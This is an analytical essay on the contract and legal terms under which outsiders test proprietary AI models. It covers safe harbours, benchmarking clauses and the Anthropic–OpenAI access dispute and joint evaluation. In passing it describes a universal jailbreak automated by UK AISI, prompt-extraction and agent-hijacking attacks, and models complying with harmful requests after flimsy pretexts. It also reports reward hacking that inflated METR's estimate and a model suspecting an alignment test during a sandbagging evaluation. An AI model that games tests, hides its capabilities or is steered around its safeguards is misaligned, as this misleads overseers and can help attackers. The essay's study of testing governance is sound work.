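# Licence terms for third-party testing of proprietary AI models and their documentation

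## Which permissions a tester needs

Third-party testers of an AI model are people and organisations outside the company that developed it, including university researchers, non-profit organisations, specialist firms, journalists and government institutes. They measure what the model can do, look for ways around its safeguards, and check the developer's published figures about it.

Most of the strongest models are proprietary. The developer keeps the weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model responds), and outsiders can access the model only through the developer's service or on its premises. Testers also work from documentation, which is anything a developer writes about its model. The best-known kind is the system card, a public report, released with the model, on its capabilities, tests and safeguards. Technical files for regulators and internal records are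 mostly confidential.

The developer controls the model and its documentation, so it also writes most of the terms on which outsiders see them. People who want outside testing disagree about whether it should. Some would let developers set the terms. Others want developers to grant a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or otherwise penalise people whose research follows stated rules. Others care most about contracts that give testers deep access and leave them free to report what they find. Some want legislators to set the terms of access by law, as they have for products that must pass an inspection before sale.

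### A right to use a service

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a copy, usually with a licence to modify it and pass it on. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found permissive open-source licences on 61.4% of the 500 most-downloaded models on the Hugging Face repository. These are copyright licences, and Chae and colleagues doubt that copyright covers weights, since it protects human authorship. For a tester, though, the licence matters less than having the copy, which a researcher can run on a private machine, attack, and test again in the same way a year later. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) wrote that one reason so much outside testing had gone to Meta's Llama models was that testers don't need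 an account, which the developer could close.

A customer of a proprietary model gets access to it but no copy. OpenAI's Services Agreement covers businesses and users of its API (application programming interface, which lets a customer's software send prompts and receive answers). The May 2025 version grants a "non-exclusive right to access and use the Services" but no ownership of anything behind them.

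The developer can revoke such a right. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024), since replaced, Anthropic could drop any customer on 30 days' notice without giving a reason, and could suspend access if it reasonably believed that the customer was breaking its use restrictions. The developer can also change the service while a tester is using it. OpenAI's agreement allows it to update its services and lets the customer leave if an update removes something material. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) traced the model name deepseek-chat in DeepSeek's service through ten documented releases in nineteen months. The developer can also see the tester's prompts, which it usually cannot do if it has given the model's weights away.

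### Four kinds of condition

The conditions on this right concern access, use, publication and redistribution. A tester who has permission of one kind may well lack another.

Access conditions determine who may use the model, which version they get, how deep their access goes and how long it lasts. With black-box access, the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box access extends to the weights, the internal activations or the code. Between these, a developer can reveal the probabilities the model gave to each possible next word or its written-out reasoning (the chain of thought), or supply a "helpful-only" version that answers any request, however harmful. Duration matters because developers retire models. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service kept listing it until 10 September, according to Abraham and Bucknall.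 A tester halfway through a study on Anthropic's API would have had to switch to another service or end the study.

Use conditions determine which tests a person with access may run. Developers' usage policies list forbidden purposes, and these can rule out harmless research. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. It found restrictions on inferring emotions, impersonation and deception that could apply to ordinary psychology experiments. OpenAI required its own review and approval for national-security uses, but the paper found no link to a way to request it. Two other clauses can restrict people who measure models. A competing-use clause bars using a service or its outputs to build or improve a rival product, and a benchmarking clause bars measuring a product's performance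 or publishing the measurements.

Publication conditions determine who must agree before findings are published. An approval right lets the developer block publication until it consents in writing. A narrower redaction right lets it remove specified confidential information from a report. Both rights belong to negotiated contracts; ordinary customers do not normally submit their findings to anyone. Public terms may still affect what a tester can publish. OpenAI's Services Agreement, for example, forbids either party to make public statements about their relationship without written permission. The drafters probably did not have methods sections in mind, but a cautious university lawyer might ask whether the clause covers one that mentions an API account.

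Redistribution conditions govern which outputs, prompts and documents a tester may share. OpenAI assigns its rights in the outputs to the customer, as Anthropic did in 2024, but the competing-use clause still applies, so the customer is not completely free to share them. An OpenAI business customer can request the independent auditor's report on the company's security once a year, but may not publish it because it counts as OpenAI's confidential information.

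### Three routes to a model

The quickest route is to accept the public customer terms. A tester who does this can start the same day and publish without review, but gets mostly black-box access and is bound by the same prohibitions as every other customer. Finding out which prohibitions apply also takes work. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover individual users of ChatGPT, and its business terms cover API customers. Davidson and colleagues had trouble working out which of Google's several policies applied to Gemini.

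Research programmes have standard terms too, but people must apply or keep to a set list of subjects. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety and security researchers to apply to try its next models. OpenAI also runs a Safety Bug Bounty, which rewards reports of flaws in listed scenarios, such as hostile text that hijacks an AI agent into leaking its user's data. The attack has to work at least half the time. A bounty suits someone who has found a particular flaw much better than someone who wants to measure how a model behaves on average. The developer generally picks the participants in access programmes, which *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) describes as a risk of favouritism. Longpre and colleagues had earlier complained that programmes often did not tell applicants they had been rejected, so people kept waiting.

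Independent researchers test under public terms or a standard programme, while evaluators are outside organisations that negotiate their own contracts and can get much more access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving evaluators early versions of GPT-5, versions with fewer safeguards and, in several cases, the chain of thought. Much of this is pre-release testing, on a version the public cannot yet use. In return, evaluators sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids sharing information defined as confidential, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. OpenAI offers to pay evaluators and says that no payment depends on the result.

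So the tester who sees most of the model has the least freedom to talk about it, at least on OpenAI's terms.

### What a breach can bring

Developers usually penalise a breach of their terms by closing the user's account, which they can do without going to court. OpenAI reserves the right to suspend ChatGPT users it finds in breach, and lets them appeal to its own support team. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Anthropic also cut off OpenAI's API access in July 2025 under a competing-use clause, and Abraham and Bucknall cite press reports that benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns.

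A provider bringing a contract claim alleges that the tester broke a promise, and seeks money or an order to stop. Under OpenAI's Services Agreement, disputes go to arbitration, where a private decision-maker rules instead of a court. Normally neither side owes the other for indirect losses such as lost profits, but a customer who breaks the use restrictions loses that protection. Total liability is still capped at a year's payments unless the customer acted with gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A tester who deliberately tries to get past a safeguard might find it hard to argue that any misconduct was not wilful.

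The remaining claims come from general law. The statutes named here are American, as most of the large developers are.

- Copyright law stops people from copying or distributing a protected work without permission.
- Anti-circumvention law stops people from breaking a technical lock that controls access to such a work. The US rule is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA).
- Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because its holder keeps it secret, against people who obtain or disclose it improperly.
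- Computer-misuse law covers entering a computer without authorisation or going beyond the authorisation one has. The US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

Some of these laws allow some security research. Some violations of the DMCA and the CFAA are also crimes, and a developer's promise not to sue does not prevent prosecution.

In December 2025, a federal judge in New York held that ignoring a robots.txt file, which many websites use to ask crawlers to keep out, does not violate the anti-circumvention rule (Stein, 2025). The ruling, in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, dismissed part of the publisher Ziff Davis's suit against OpenAI over its web crawling. Barry Sookman (2025) calls it the first such decision in AI copyright litigation. A restriction in the terms of service is much like a robots.txt file, since both state a rule without enforcing it.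 A rate limit, or a filter that blocks certain prompts, is more like a lock, and the ruling leaves open how a court would treat a tester who got past one.

One company has pleaded nearly all of these claims at once. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which runs an AI service for medical information, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, over dozens of prompts allegedly meant to make the service reveal its hidden instructions. It alleged computer misuse, circumvention, breach of contract and theft of trade secrets. Pathway answered that prompting a public interface is lawful reverse engineering, as JD Supra reported. OpenEvidence dropped the case that October after a defendant in another of its suits bought Pathway, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). It plans to press the same allegations against the buyer. The complaint involved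 a rival and allegedly stolen credentials, so it is a poor guide to what an honest researcher faces. But Klyman and colleagues recall that OpenAI, seeking to dismiss a suit by a critic, the *New York Times*, also alleged that the newspaper's research into ChatGPT amounted to hacking.

### Checking a refusal rate

Suppose a system card gives a refusal rate of 98% for harmful requests. An independent researcher wants to check the figure by sending 5,000 prompts to the public interface, then publish the result and share the transcripts.

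| Step | Permission needed | Terms that could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Open an account and select the version in the system card | Access, to that version | Rules on who may register; retirement of the version |
| Send 5,000 prompts by script | Access at that volume; use of automation | Limits on request rates; bans on automated extraction |
| Ask for things the model should refuse | Use, for requests of a forbidden kind | Usage policy; ban on bypassing safeguards |
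| Publish the measured rate | Publication | Benchmarking clause; broad reading of a competing-use clause |
| Share the transcripts | Redistribution | Competing-use clause; rules on harmful content; confidentiality, if the model is unreleased |

The first problem is identifying the model version. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and Abraham and Bucknall found nothing in the card to connect the two. Of the nine providers they examined, only Anthropic named a fixed version that a customer could call, and none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering was the one documented. No permission in the public terms solves this problem, so if the researcher gets 95%, the developer can always reply that the test was run on a different model.

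A tester may need thousands of prompts to measure a rate precisely. If the true rate is 98%, a sample of 100 prompts will usually land within about 2.7 percentage points of it, and a sample of 5,000 within about 0.4. The larger sample would clearly reveal a true rate of 96%, which the smaller one could easily miss. But typing 5,000 prompts by hand, at a minute each, takes 83 hours, and OpenAI's terms for individuals forbid extracting output by program. The API is built for use by programs, but it may not match the consumer product. *Testing the Black Box* (2026), a study of health chatbots, explains that the consumer product may add account memory, routing between models and its own safety layers, all of which a test through the API misses. Testing through the API is enough if the system card describes the bare model, but not if the researcher wants to know what the public encounters.

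A tester also needs permission to send the prompts themselves. Longpre and colleagues write that usage policies generally prohibit inputs that draw out undesirable outputs. A refusal test consists almost entirely of such inputs. On one reading, the researcher breaks the policy only when the model answers, which is the failure the test is meant to detect. Whichever reading is right, an account that sends thousands of harmful requests looks much like a malicious user's. Plain requests are safer for the tester than jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat the safeguards), which also fall under the separate ban on bypassing protective measures.

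Publishing the refusal rate is probably the easier step, though Abraham and Bucknall count six of nine providers as restricting benchmarking. They quote an explicit benchmarking clause only from Cohere. For the other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI), they rely on restrictions on competing use that could plausibly cover benchmarking. That reading is weak for a university researcher, since counting refusals builds no rival product. It is much stronger for a tester employed by a competitor, such as OpenAI, whose API access Anthropic revoked in July 2025, citing a breach of its terms.

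The transcripts are harder to publish. At a 98% refusal rate, about 100 of the 5,000 will contain an answer the model should have withheld, and other people need those transcripts to check the finding. As between the researcher and OpenAI, the researcher owns the transcripts. But publishing them may spread the harmful material that the usage policy is meant to contain, and anyone who trains a competing model on them does what the competing-use clause forbids. Some transcripts may also reproduce other people's copyrighted text.

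Under a negotiated contract, an evaluator could ask for the exact model version, permission to use the harmful prompts and a higher request limit before testing began. But it would then need OpenAI's written approval to publish the rate, and if the model was still unreleased on the proposed publication date, OpenAI's standard wording would make all 5,000 outputs confidential.

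## The case for terms set by the developer

The case for letting developers write the terms rests on four risks. Outsiders may learn trade secrets, rivals may copy a model by training on its answers, people who want dangerous help may pose as researchers, and published findings may show attackers what to do. Each risk is real for some kinds of testing, but developers write one set of public terms for everybody, and some clauses also apply to tests that carry none of these risks.

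### What developers want to protect

Trade-secret law in the United States lets people work out a secret by studying a product they obtained honestly. Pathway Medical relied on this rule when it defended its prompts to OpenEvidence as lawful reverse engineering. A developer that wants more protection has to get it by contract, such as through a licence term that bans reverse engineering. Invited evaluators are a bigger worry because they may see far more than a customer does. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, published a report on third-party assessments in August 2025. The report recommends giving evaluators "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and weights.

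A rival can copy a model without its weights by sending it a great many prompts and training a smaller model to imitate the answers, which is called distillation. Copyright gives the developer little help if, like OpenAI, it has assigned the outputs to the customer. The developer then depends on a clause against competing use, which binds only the people who agreed to it. Once a tester posts a large set of transcripts, a rival that never opened an account can train on them. So a developer has some reason to worry about what even an honest researcher publishes, though 5,000 answers of which 98% are refusals would be of little use to a rival.

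The third risk is misuse presented as research. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, had simulated users ask OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for bomb recipes, help with buying nuclear material and advice on attacking sporting events. Occasionally the models complied only after the user tried again or offered a flimsy pretext, such as needing the information for research. A developer can check who is asking through an application or a contract, instead of relying on the user's word as the model must. But an attacker would seldom have needed the pretext, because a direct request was enough in most cases. The testers had also had some of the filters around the models turned off, so the public service may have blocked more.

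Some test findings are dangerous to publish. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how experts at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, attacked GPT-5.5. They found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern that got the model to produce forbidden cyber content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build software that inserted the pattern automatically and kept it in place through long tasks. Publishing that software would give attackers a finished tool. Because the model runs on OpenAI's own servers, OpenAI can also fix the flaw for all users at once, if it is told before the finding is made public.

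A test can cause harm before any results are published. After incidents in outside cyber evaluations of its models, OpenAI announced that it would review how it handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and what it expects on isolation, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test. Someone has to settle these matters before testing begins, and the developer is an obvious candidate.

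These arguments hardly apply to a researcher who asks a released model 500 history questions and posts the score. Whether that researcher needs permission depends on the wording of the public terms.

### What the public terms forbid

OpenAI's terms for individual users and its terms for businesses differ on points that matter to testers.

| Subject | OpenAI, terms for individuals (in force from 1 January 2026) | OpenAI, terms for businesses and API customers (May 2025) |
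|---|---|---|
| Competing use | No using output to "develop models that compete with OpenAI" | Much the same, "except for a Permitted Exception" |
| Benchmarking | No clause | No clause among the restrictions |
| Reverse engineering | No trying to discover "source code or underlying components", unless the law overrides the ban | No reverse engineering of "any aspect of the Services" |
| Automated collection | No extracting data or output "automatically or programmatically" | No extracting data "other than as permitted through the Services" |
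| Bypassing safeguards | No bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations" | The same words |

OpenAI replaced the business version at the start of 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms.

As in the refusal-rate example, anyone who tests by script has to use the API to stay within the terms. The ban on bypassing safeguards applies to both the API and ChatGPT, with no exception for research.

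The business terms have also changed. The list of restrictions in OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023), dated November of that year, did not mention bypassing safeguards, though customers also had to follow OpenAI's separate policies. The competing-use clause had two written exceptions. Customers could fine-tune OpenAI's own models on outputs, and they could train models that classify or organise data, as long as they didn't distribute or sell those models. The second exception is useful to testers because a team that scores thousands of answers will often train a small classifier to separate refusals from compliance. The 2023 wording allowed this, but a team that released its classifier so that others could repeat the work would have lost the exception's protection.

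Anthropic's competing-use clause is broader than OpenAI's. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) quoted Anthropic's commercial terms in August 2025 as barring customers from using the service "to build a competing product or service". Training a competing model was only one example, and Anthropic could approve exceptions. The same passage barred reverse engineering and duplicating the service. OpenAI's clause applies only when a customer uses the output to develop a model, whereas Anthropic's covers any use of the service to build a competing product or service. An engineer who consults Claude while building a rival product, without training anything on its answers, could breach Anthropic's wording but probably not OpenAI's.

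Cohere is a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses. Its terms, as Abraham and Bucknall read them in May 2026, forbid using the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". Because the phrase puts benchmarking beside competition, a university researcher could argue that Cohere meant to restrict only competitors, but the wording covers everyone.

### The DeWitt clause

Cohere's wording has a long history in the database industry. In 1983 David DeWitt and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin published a comparison of database systems in which Oracle's did badly. Oracle then added a licence term that forbade customers to publish benchmark results without its consent. Other database companies copied it, and people in the industry still call it a DeWitt clause. The companies' argument was that a tester who sets up a database badly can make it look slow, and that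 more people will see the bad result than the correction.

Clauses that stop customers from publishing benchmark results have since become harder to enforce. In 2003 a New York court ordered Network Associates, which sold the McAfee antivirus programs, to stop telling customers that they could not publish reviews or benchmark results without its consent. The court objected to the misleading way the company had presented the rule, so the decision did not void benchmarking clauses in general. Congress went further for individuals with the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, which voids terms in standard contracts that stop people from publishing reviews of what they bought, and counts performance assessments as reviews. A researcher who signs up for a model as an individual might be able to rely on the Act, but a university that holds the account in its own name probably could not.

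Some sellers have voluntarily dropped the ban on publishing benchmarks. The database company Databricks removed its ban in 2021. Amazon's cloud service lets customers publish benchmarks if they disclose enough for someone else to repeat the test and let Amazon benchmark their products in return. Requiring disclosure addresses the complaint about careless testers better than a ban does, because the seller can see a bad set-up and respond to it.

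Benchmarking clauses can also affect models whose weights anyone may download. Abraham and Bucknall report that Together AI, which runs such models on its own machines for paying customers, prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking". A tester with enough hardware can avoid that clause by running the model elsewhere, which isn't possible with a proprietary model.

### Six of nine providers

Abraham and Bucknall count six of nine providers as restrictive based on one yes-or-no question, from a scorecard of 29, about whether the terms permit benchmarking and publication of the results. One person scored every provider from public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author then checked whether the quoted evidence supported each score but did not rescore the providers. Abraham and Bucknall leave measuring how often two raters would agree to later work.

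They might well disagree on this question, because the paper has two versions of the scoring rule. In the main text, a provider fails if its terms contain either a benchmarking clause or a restriction on competing products. In the appendix, it fails if it prohibits benchmarking outright or imposes restrictions that would "reasonably prevent" outside evaluation or publication. OpenAI's competing-use clause makes it fail automatically under the first version, but doesn't seem to be enough under the second, since a professor who counts refusals isn't developing a model. Abraham and Bucknall write that OpenAI's terms of use restrict "competing-system benchmarking", but the terms in force since January 2026 don't mention benchmarking.

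A rater who counted only explicit bans would count one of the nine providers, Cohere. The figure of six is better read as the number of providers whose terms could make a cautious tester hesitate. This matters because a university's lawyers may refuse a project over a clause that no court would apply to it, but it is a much weaker finding than that six developers forbid outsiders to measure their models.

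The count can also miss restrictions. Meta, DeepSeek and AI21 passed, but the rule in the main text passes any provider whose terms have neither kind of clause, whatever else they forbid. Other clauses may matter more to safety researchers. OpenAI's ban on bypassing safety mitigations plainly covers tests that use jailbreaks, while its competing-use clause hardly applies to them. If Abraham and Bucknall had asked which providers let outsiders attack their safeguards and publish the results, OpenAI would have failed for a much stronger reason.

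### Anthropic withdraws OpenAI's access

Abraham and Bucknall cite Anthropic's decision to cut off OpenAI in July 2025 as evidence that developers enforce competing-use clauses against benchmarking. The two companies' statements to the press only partly fit that reading.

Anthropic's complaint was about product development. Its spokesperson, Christopher Nulty, told the magazine *WIRED* that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, before the launch of GPT-5, and called this a direct violation of the terms. OpenAI brought up benchmarking in its own defence. Its chief communications officer, Hannah Wong, said it was "industry standard" to evaluate other companies' systems to measure progress and improve safety, as Crouse reported on 4 August.

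OpenAI connected Claude to its internal tools through the API and systematically compared it with its own models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, which relays *WIRED*'s reporting. The tests covered coding and creative writing as well as prompts about self-harm, defamation and child sexual abuse material. Such comparisons can serve safety and product development at once. A company that learns where its rival's model refuses and its own complies can publish the difference, adjust its own model, or do both, and the rival can't tell from the API traffic which it intends.

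Anthropic said it would continue to allow API access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, which it too called standard practice in the industry. It did not claim that its terms ruled out benchmarking. Crouse took the statement about access as a promise to OpenAI in particular, but The Decoder reported that Anthropic had not made clear whether OpenAI would still qualify. Either way, the statement helps independent researchers understand how Anthropic interprets its own clause, although it was made to journalists and is not a term of the contract.

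Anthropic has also withdrawn access when testing was not in dispute. A month earlier, it had cut off most access to Claude for Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan cited a shortage of computing power, and said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". A company may choose its customers, and the commercial terms that Anthropic published in 2024 let it drop one with 30 days' notice. Deleting the competing-use clause would therefore not have secured OpenAI's access. The clause also gives a developer a reason to close the account of a critic whose results it dislikes, but the developer may be able to close the account without a reason.

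OpenAI called the decision disappointing and pointed out that it had not cut off Anthropic in return.

### Two rivals test each other by agreement

In June and early July 2025, shortly before the dispute became public, the same two companies had tested each other's released models by agreement. Each ran its in-house safety tests through the other's public API and relaxed some of the filters around its own models so that the other's tests could run. They published the results on 27 August, nearly four weeks after the news of the withdrawal.

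Anthropic's team used an automated auditor, a version of Claude that plays the user and makes up scenarios as it goes. The team based its misuse scores on about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. Bowman and colleagues found that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were considerably more likely to help with harmful requests.

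OpenAI (2025) also found mixed results when it tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models were very good at keeping hidden instructions secret, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In tests for invented facts, they declined to answer up to 70% of the time, which reduced their errors but made them less useful.

This exercise is good evidence for terms set by agreement. Only the developer can lower a model's filters for a tester. A safe harbour would protect the tester from punishment, but it would leave the filters in place. Testing under the agreement also produced findings that embarrassed both sides, and both published them after exchanging results to avoid misunderstandings.

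The testing exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI is weaker evidence that developers will offer such terms to others. Each company had a leading model that the other wanted to test, and a university has nothing comparable to offer. Access was limited even between the two companies. Anthropic's team could not run tests that depend on a model's private reasoning, and it left out o3-pro, then OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because its tools did not work well with the API that o3-pro required. Neither company treated the results as a precise comparison.

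Both companies also gained something for their own products. Bowman and colleagues write that Anthropic learned about its models' limitations from OpenAI's findings, and that it had improved its own tools by testing OpenAI's models. A strict reader of Anthropic's clause might call that using a rival's service to build a competing product, but nobody objected because both companies had consented.

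### What developers propose for outside testers

The Frontier Model Forum's report is the nearest thing to a joint position of the large developers on outside testing. It describes what members do or are considering and does not bind them. It separates three jobs that an evaluator might do, each needing different access:

- *Confirmation* means checking the developer's own work. The evaluator may rerun a test, review its design, or examine whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion that a model is safe enough to release.
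- *Robustness* testing means bringing different methods. The evaluator designs its own tests or attacks the safeguards, and needs much more time with the model. A version with limited safety training can help.
- *Supplementation* means lending the developer expertise or staff that it lacks, such as biologists who can judge whether an answer would help someone make a weapon.

Confirmation is the job closest to checking a system card, but the Forum acknowledges that rerunning a test may require a nearly identical version of the model and the full procedure, from the exact prompts to the scoring rules. It recommends this kind of check particularly for results that are surprising or close to a danger threshold, such as a developer's report that its model fell just short of being able to do AI research by itself. But the Forum also wants evaluators to receive no more information than the job requires,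 and it accepts that some tests rely on company secrets or on systems that a developer can't safely share. The developer decides how to balance these needs, and it also has the most to lose from a failed replication.

Under this plan the developer chooses the evaluator, the timing and the depth of access. Evaluators must show that they can handle sensitive material before receiving it, and must work under confidentiality agreements. These are reasonable conditions for handing over a model without safeguards. The Forum presents outside assessment as a complement to internal testing, useful "where appropriate", and lists accreditation, funding and rules for sharing findings as matters still to work out. The report deals with evaluators whom a developer has engaged, so its conditions do nothing for independent researchers.

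OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 describes how an outside test can go wrong. Modern models work as agents inside a harness, the surrounding software that gives them tools, keeps track of what they have done and lets them retry. A poor harness or a small budget of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) makes a model look weaker than it is. When UK AISI raised the budget in one set of cyber tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million.

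Scores can also be too high. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a person would need. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes were reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the test instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

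OpenAI concludes that evaluators should report the claim they were testing, the harness, the budget and their checks for such errors. Database companies made a similar argument about unfair tests, and Oracle required its consent before anyone published results. Asking for disclosure is a much better response to the same worry. OpenAI makes disclosure subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns", but the playbook doesn't specify who decides whether a concern is serious enough. It also doesn't cover publication rights or licence terms.

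OpenAI also gives evaluators guidance on getting the best performance out of its models, and asks those who measure capabilities to run at least a baseline test through Codex. METR and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, have had access to reasoning traces in OpenAI evaluations since GPT-5. The traces mattered in Apollo's test of GPT-5.5, in which the model was told that a high score might lead OpenAI to block its release or remove some of its abilities. It still answered correctly, so its answers alone showed little sign of underperforming on purpose. But in 52% of those samples, the traces contained moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, which makes its good behaviour harder to interpret.

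According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, testing by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, has led to concrete improvements in OpenAI's systems. An independent researcher can follow most of the playbook's advice on reporting without asking anyone. But the public terms don't guarantee reasoning traces or lowered safeguards. A tester with a small budget may also get a low score that OpenAI can fairly dismiss as a failure to draw out what the model can do.

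## The case for protecting good-faith tests of released models

Anyone with an account can try to misuse a released model, and people who mean harm pay little attention to the terms of service, unlike university researchers or their lawyers. Longpre and colleagues argued in March 2024 that terms written to deter misuse therefore also discourage the people who would report weaknesses. They wanted developers to protect everyone who tests a released model in good faith and follows published rules, without requiring testers to be accepted onto a programme first.

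The proposal requires fairly little of a developer. It applies only to released models, and the developer does not have to share weights, lower its filters or pay the tester. The tester gets the same service as any other customer, and the developer promises not to sue the tester or close the account.

Longpre and colleagues started from the US Department of Justice's definition of good-faith security research. Under that definition, the researcher must be testing for, investigating or correcting a security flaw, must take care to avoid harm, and must use the findings mainly to improve safety. They widened the definition from security flaws to any behaviour that a developer's usage policy normally forbids, such as hate speech or instructions for a crime.

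### Seven developers in early 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. All seven companies published a list of forbidden uses and could close accounts to enforce it. The researchers found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Only Google and Inflection gave users any reason for enforcing the policy against them.

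OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each promised not to sue certain researchers, but the promises covered only traditional security problems such as breaking into an account. A researcher who got a model to write hate speech had no such protection. Anthropic and Meta also kept "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith, so even a security researcher who followed the rules relied on the company's goodwill.

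Cohere's usage policy went further by allowing stress tests and adversarial attacks, provided the tester reported any forbidden output immediately and used it only to document the attack responsibly. But it contained no explicit legal promise. OpenAI extended its legal promise to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" in late January 2024, after reading a draft of the paper. This is some evidence that a developer can make such a promise without much trouble.

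### Closed accounts and research that people avoided

The best-documented suspensions come from Midjourney, which makes an image generator. The artist Reid Southen, writing with Gary Marcus, reported that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". The company suspended Southen's account repeatedly, without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so he soon lost hundreds of dollars, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open a new account. Midjourney also warned in its terms that if anyone's knowing infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You". Longpre and colleagues read this as a threat against research into copyright.

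Southen is one of the paper's authors. The paper omits the details of most of the other suspensions its authors knew of, to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't check whether developers closed those accounts because of the research.

The evidence that research is being discouraged comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. Researchers described waiting to see whether somebody else got away with a test, and choosing milder attacks over dangerous ones. Some shared their results only with close contacts because they didn't know what they could safely publish. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk on the proposal, Longpre added that researchers may fear hurting their chances of a job at the company they test, which no promise about lawsuits or accounts would help with.

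Longpre and colleagues admit that the sample is skewed because it left out people whom the terms had deterred altogether, which would make the problem look smaller than it is. But they also cite about twenty published studies of attacks on released models and describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax, so the terms plainly had not stopped research in the field. Nobody knows how many projects they did stop. A survey of researchers who had abandoned projects because of the terms would be much better evidence than either the anecdotes or the list of published attacks.

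### A promise not to sue

A developer that adopted the draft legal promise would agree to four things, as long as the researcher kept to its rules for reporting flaws:

- It would treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.
- It would bring no claim under the DMCA against a researcher who got around its technical protections.
- It would waive any of its own terms that forbade the research, for that purpose only.
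- If somebody else took the researcher to court, it would make known that the research was in good faith.

Researchers would have to test only the systems the rules covered, respect other people's privacy and avoid disrupting the service. They would also report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

Under this promise, the researcher checking a 98% refusal rate could send all 5,000 harmful prompts without fearing a lawsuit from the developer. The researcher could probably publish the rate immediately, since an attacker could learn very little from a percentage, but might have to wait the 90 days before publishing the hundred or so transcripts containing harmful answers.

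For Longpre and colleagues, the most important condition is that the company must not be the sole judge of good faith. If the company and the researcher disagreed, the researcher would have to justify the work in court.

### A promise to leave the account open

The draft technical promise covers account closure, the more common penalty. A developer would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, and would reinstate any it penalised wrongly. It would also give up the right to restrict research on the grounds that the results might hurt the company. Ideally, someone outside the company would review its decisions, and the paper sketches two ways to organise this.

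One proposal is to let universities and non-profit organisations decide who gets access. Each would receive its own API keys, give them to researchers it trusted, and answer for any misuse traced to those keys. The University of Michigan has already acted as such an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. The paper concedes that a developer could pick a few friendly partners and leave out its critics. It suggests that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that shares computing resources with researchers, should help to choose the partners.

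The other way is an appeals process backed by advance registration. Before starting, researchers would file a form listing their names, institution, API key, timetable and the forbidden topics they planned to test. If the developer's systems flagged the account, its staff would look up the form and check whether the institution was recognised, whether the violations matched the plan, and whether the researcher had broken the rules on disclosure. A developer that still had concerns could suspend the account, but would have to give its reasons to the institution or the person supervising the work. It could suspend an unregistered account as before.

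Registration comes close to asking permission, though the developer would have no vote on the plan. The check on institutional affiliation is a bigger problem, because the proposal is meant to protect people regardless of who they are. Southen, whose suspensions are the paper's main example, is a co-author listed without an institution and might well have failed that check.

### Attackers who call themselves researchers

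The legal promise would help an attacker very little. Someone who wants instructions for making a weapon is unlikely to report the jailbreak that produced them, and anyone who doesn't report it loses the protection. The promise also wouldn't legalise acts that were already against the law.

Developers have good reason to close accounts quickly, because if an account stays open, an attacker may have the harmful answer long before anyone reviews the case. Registration reduces this risk, since an attacker would have to get an institution to vouch for the work or steal a researcher's key. The safeguards would also stay on, so the attacker would gain only more time to try to get around them.

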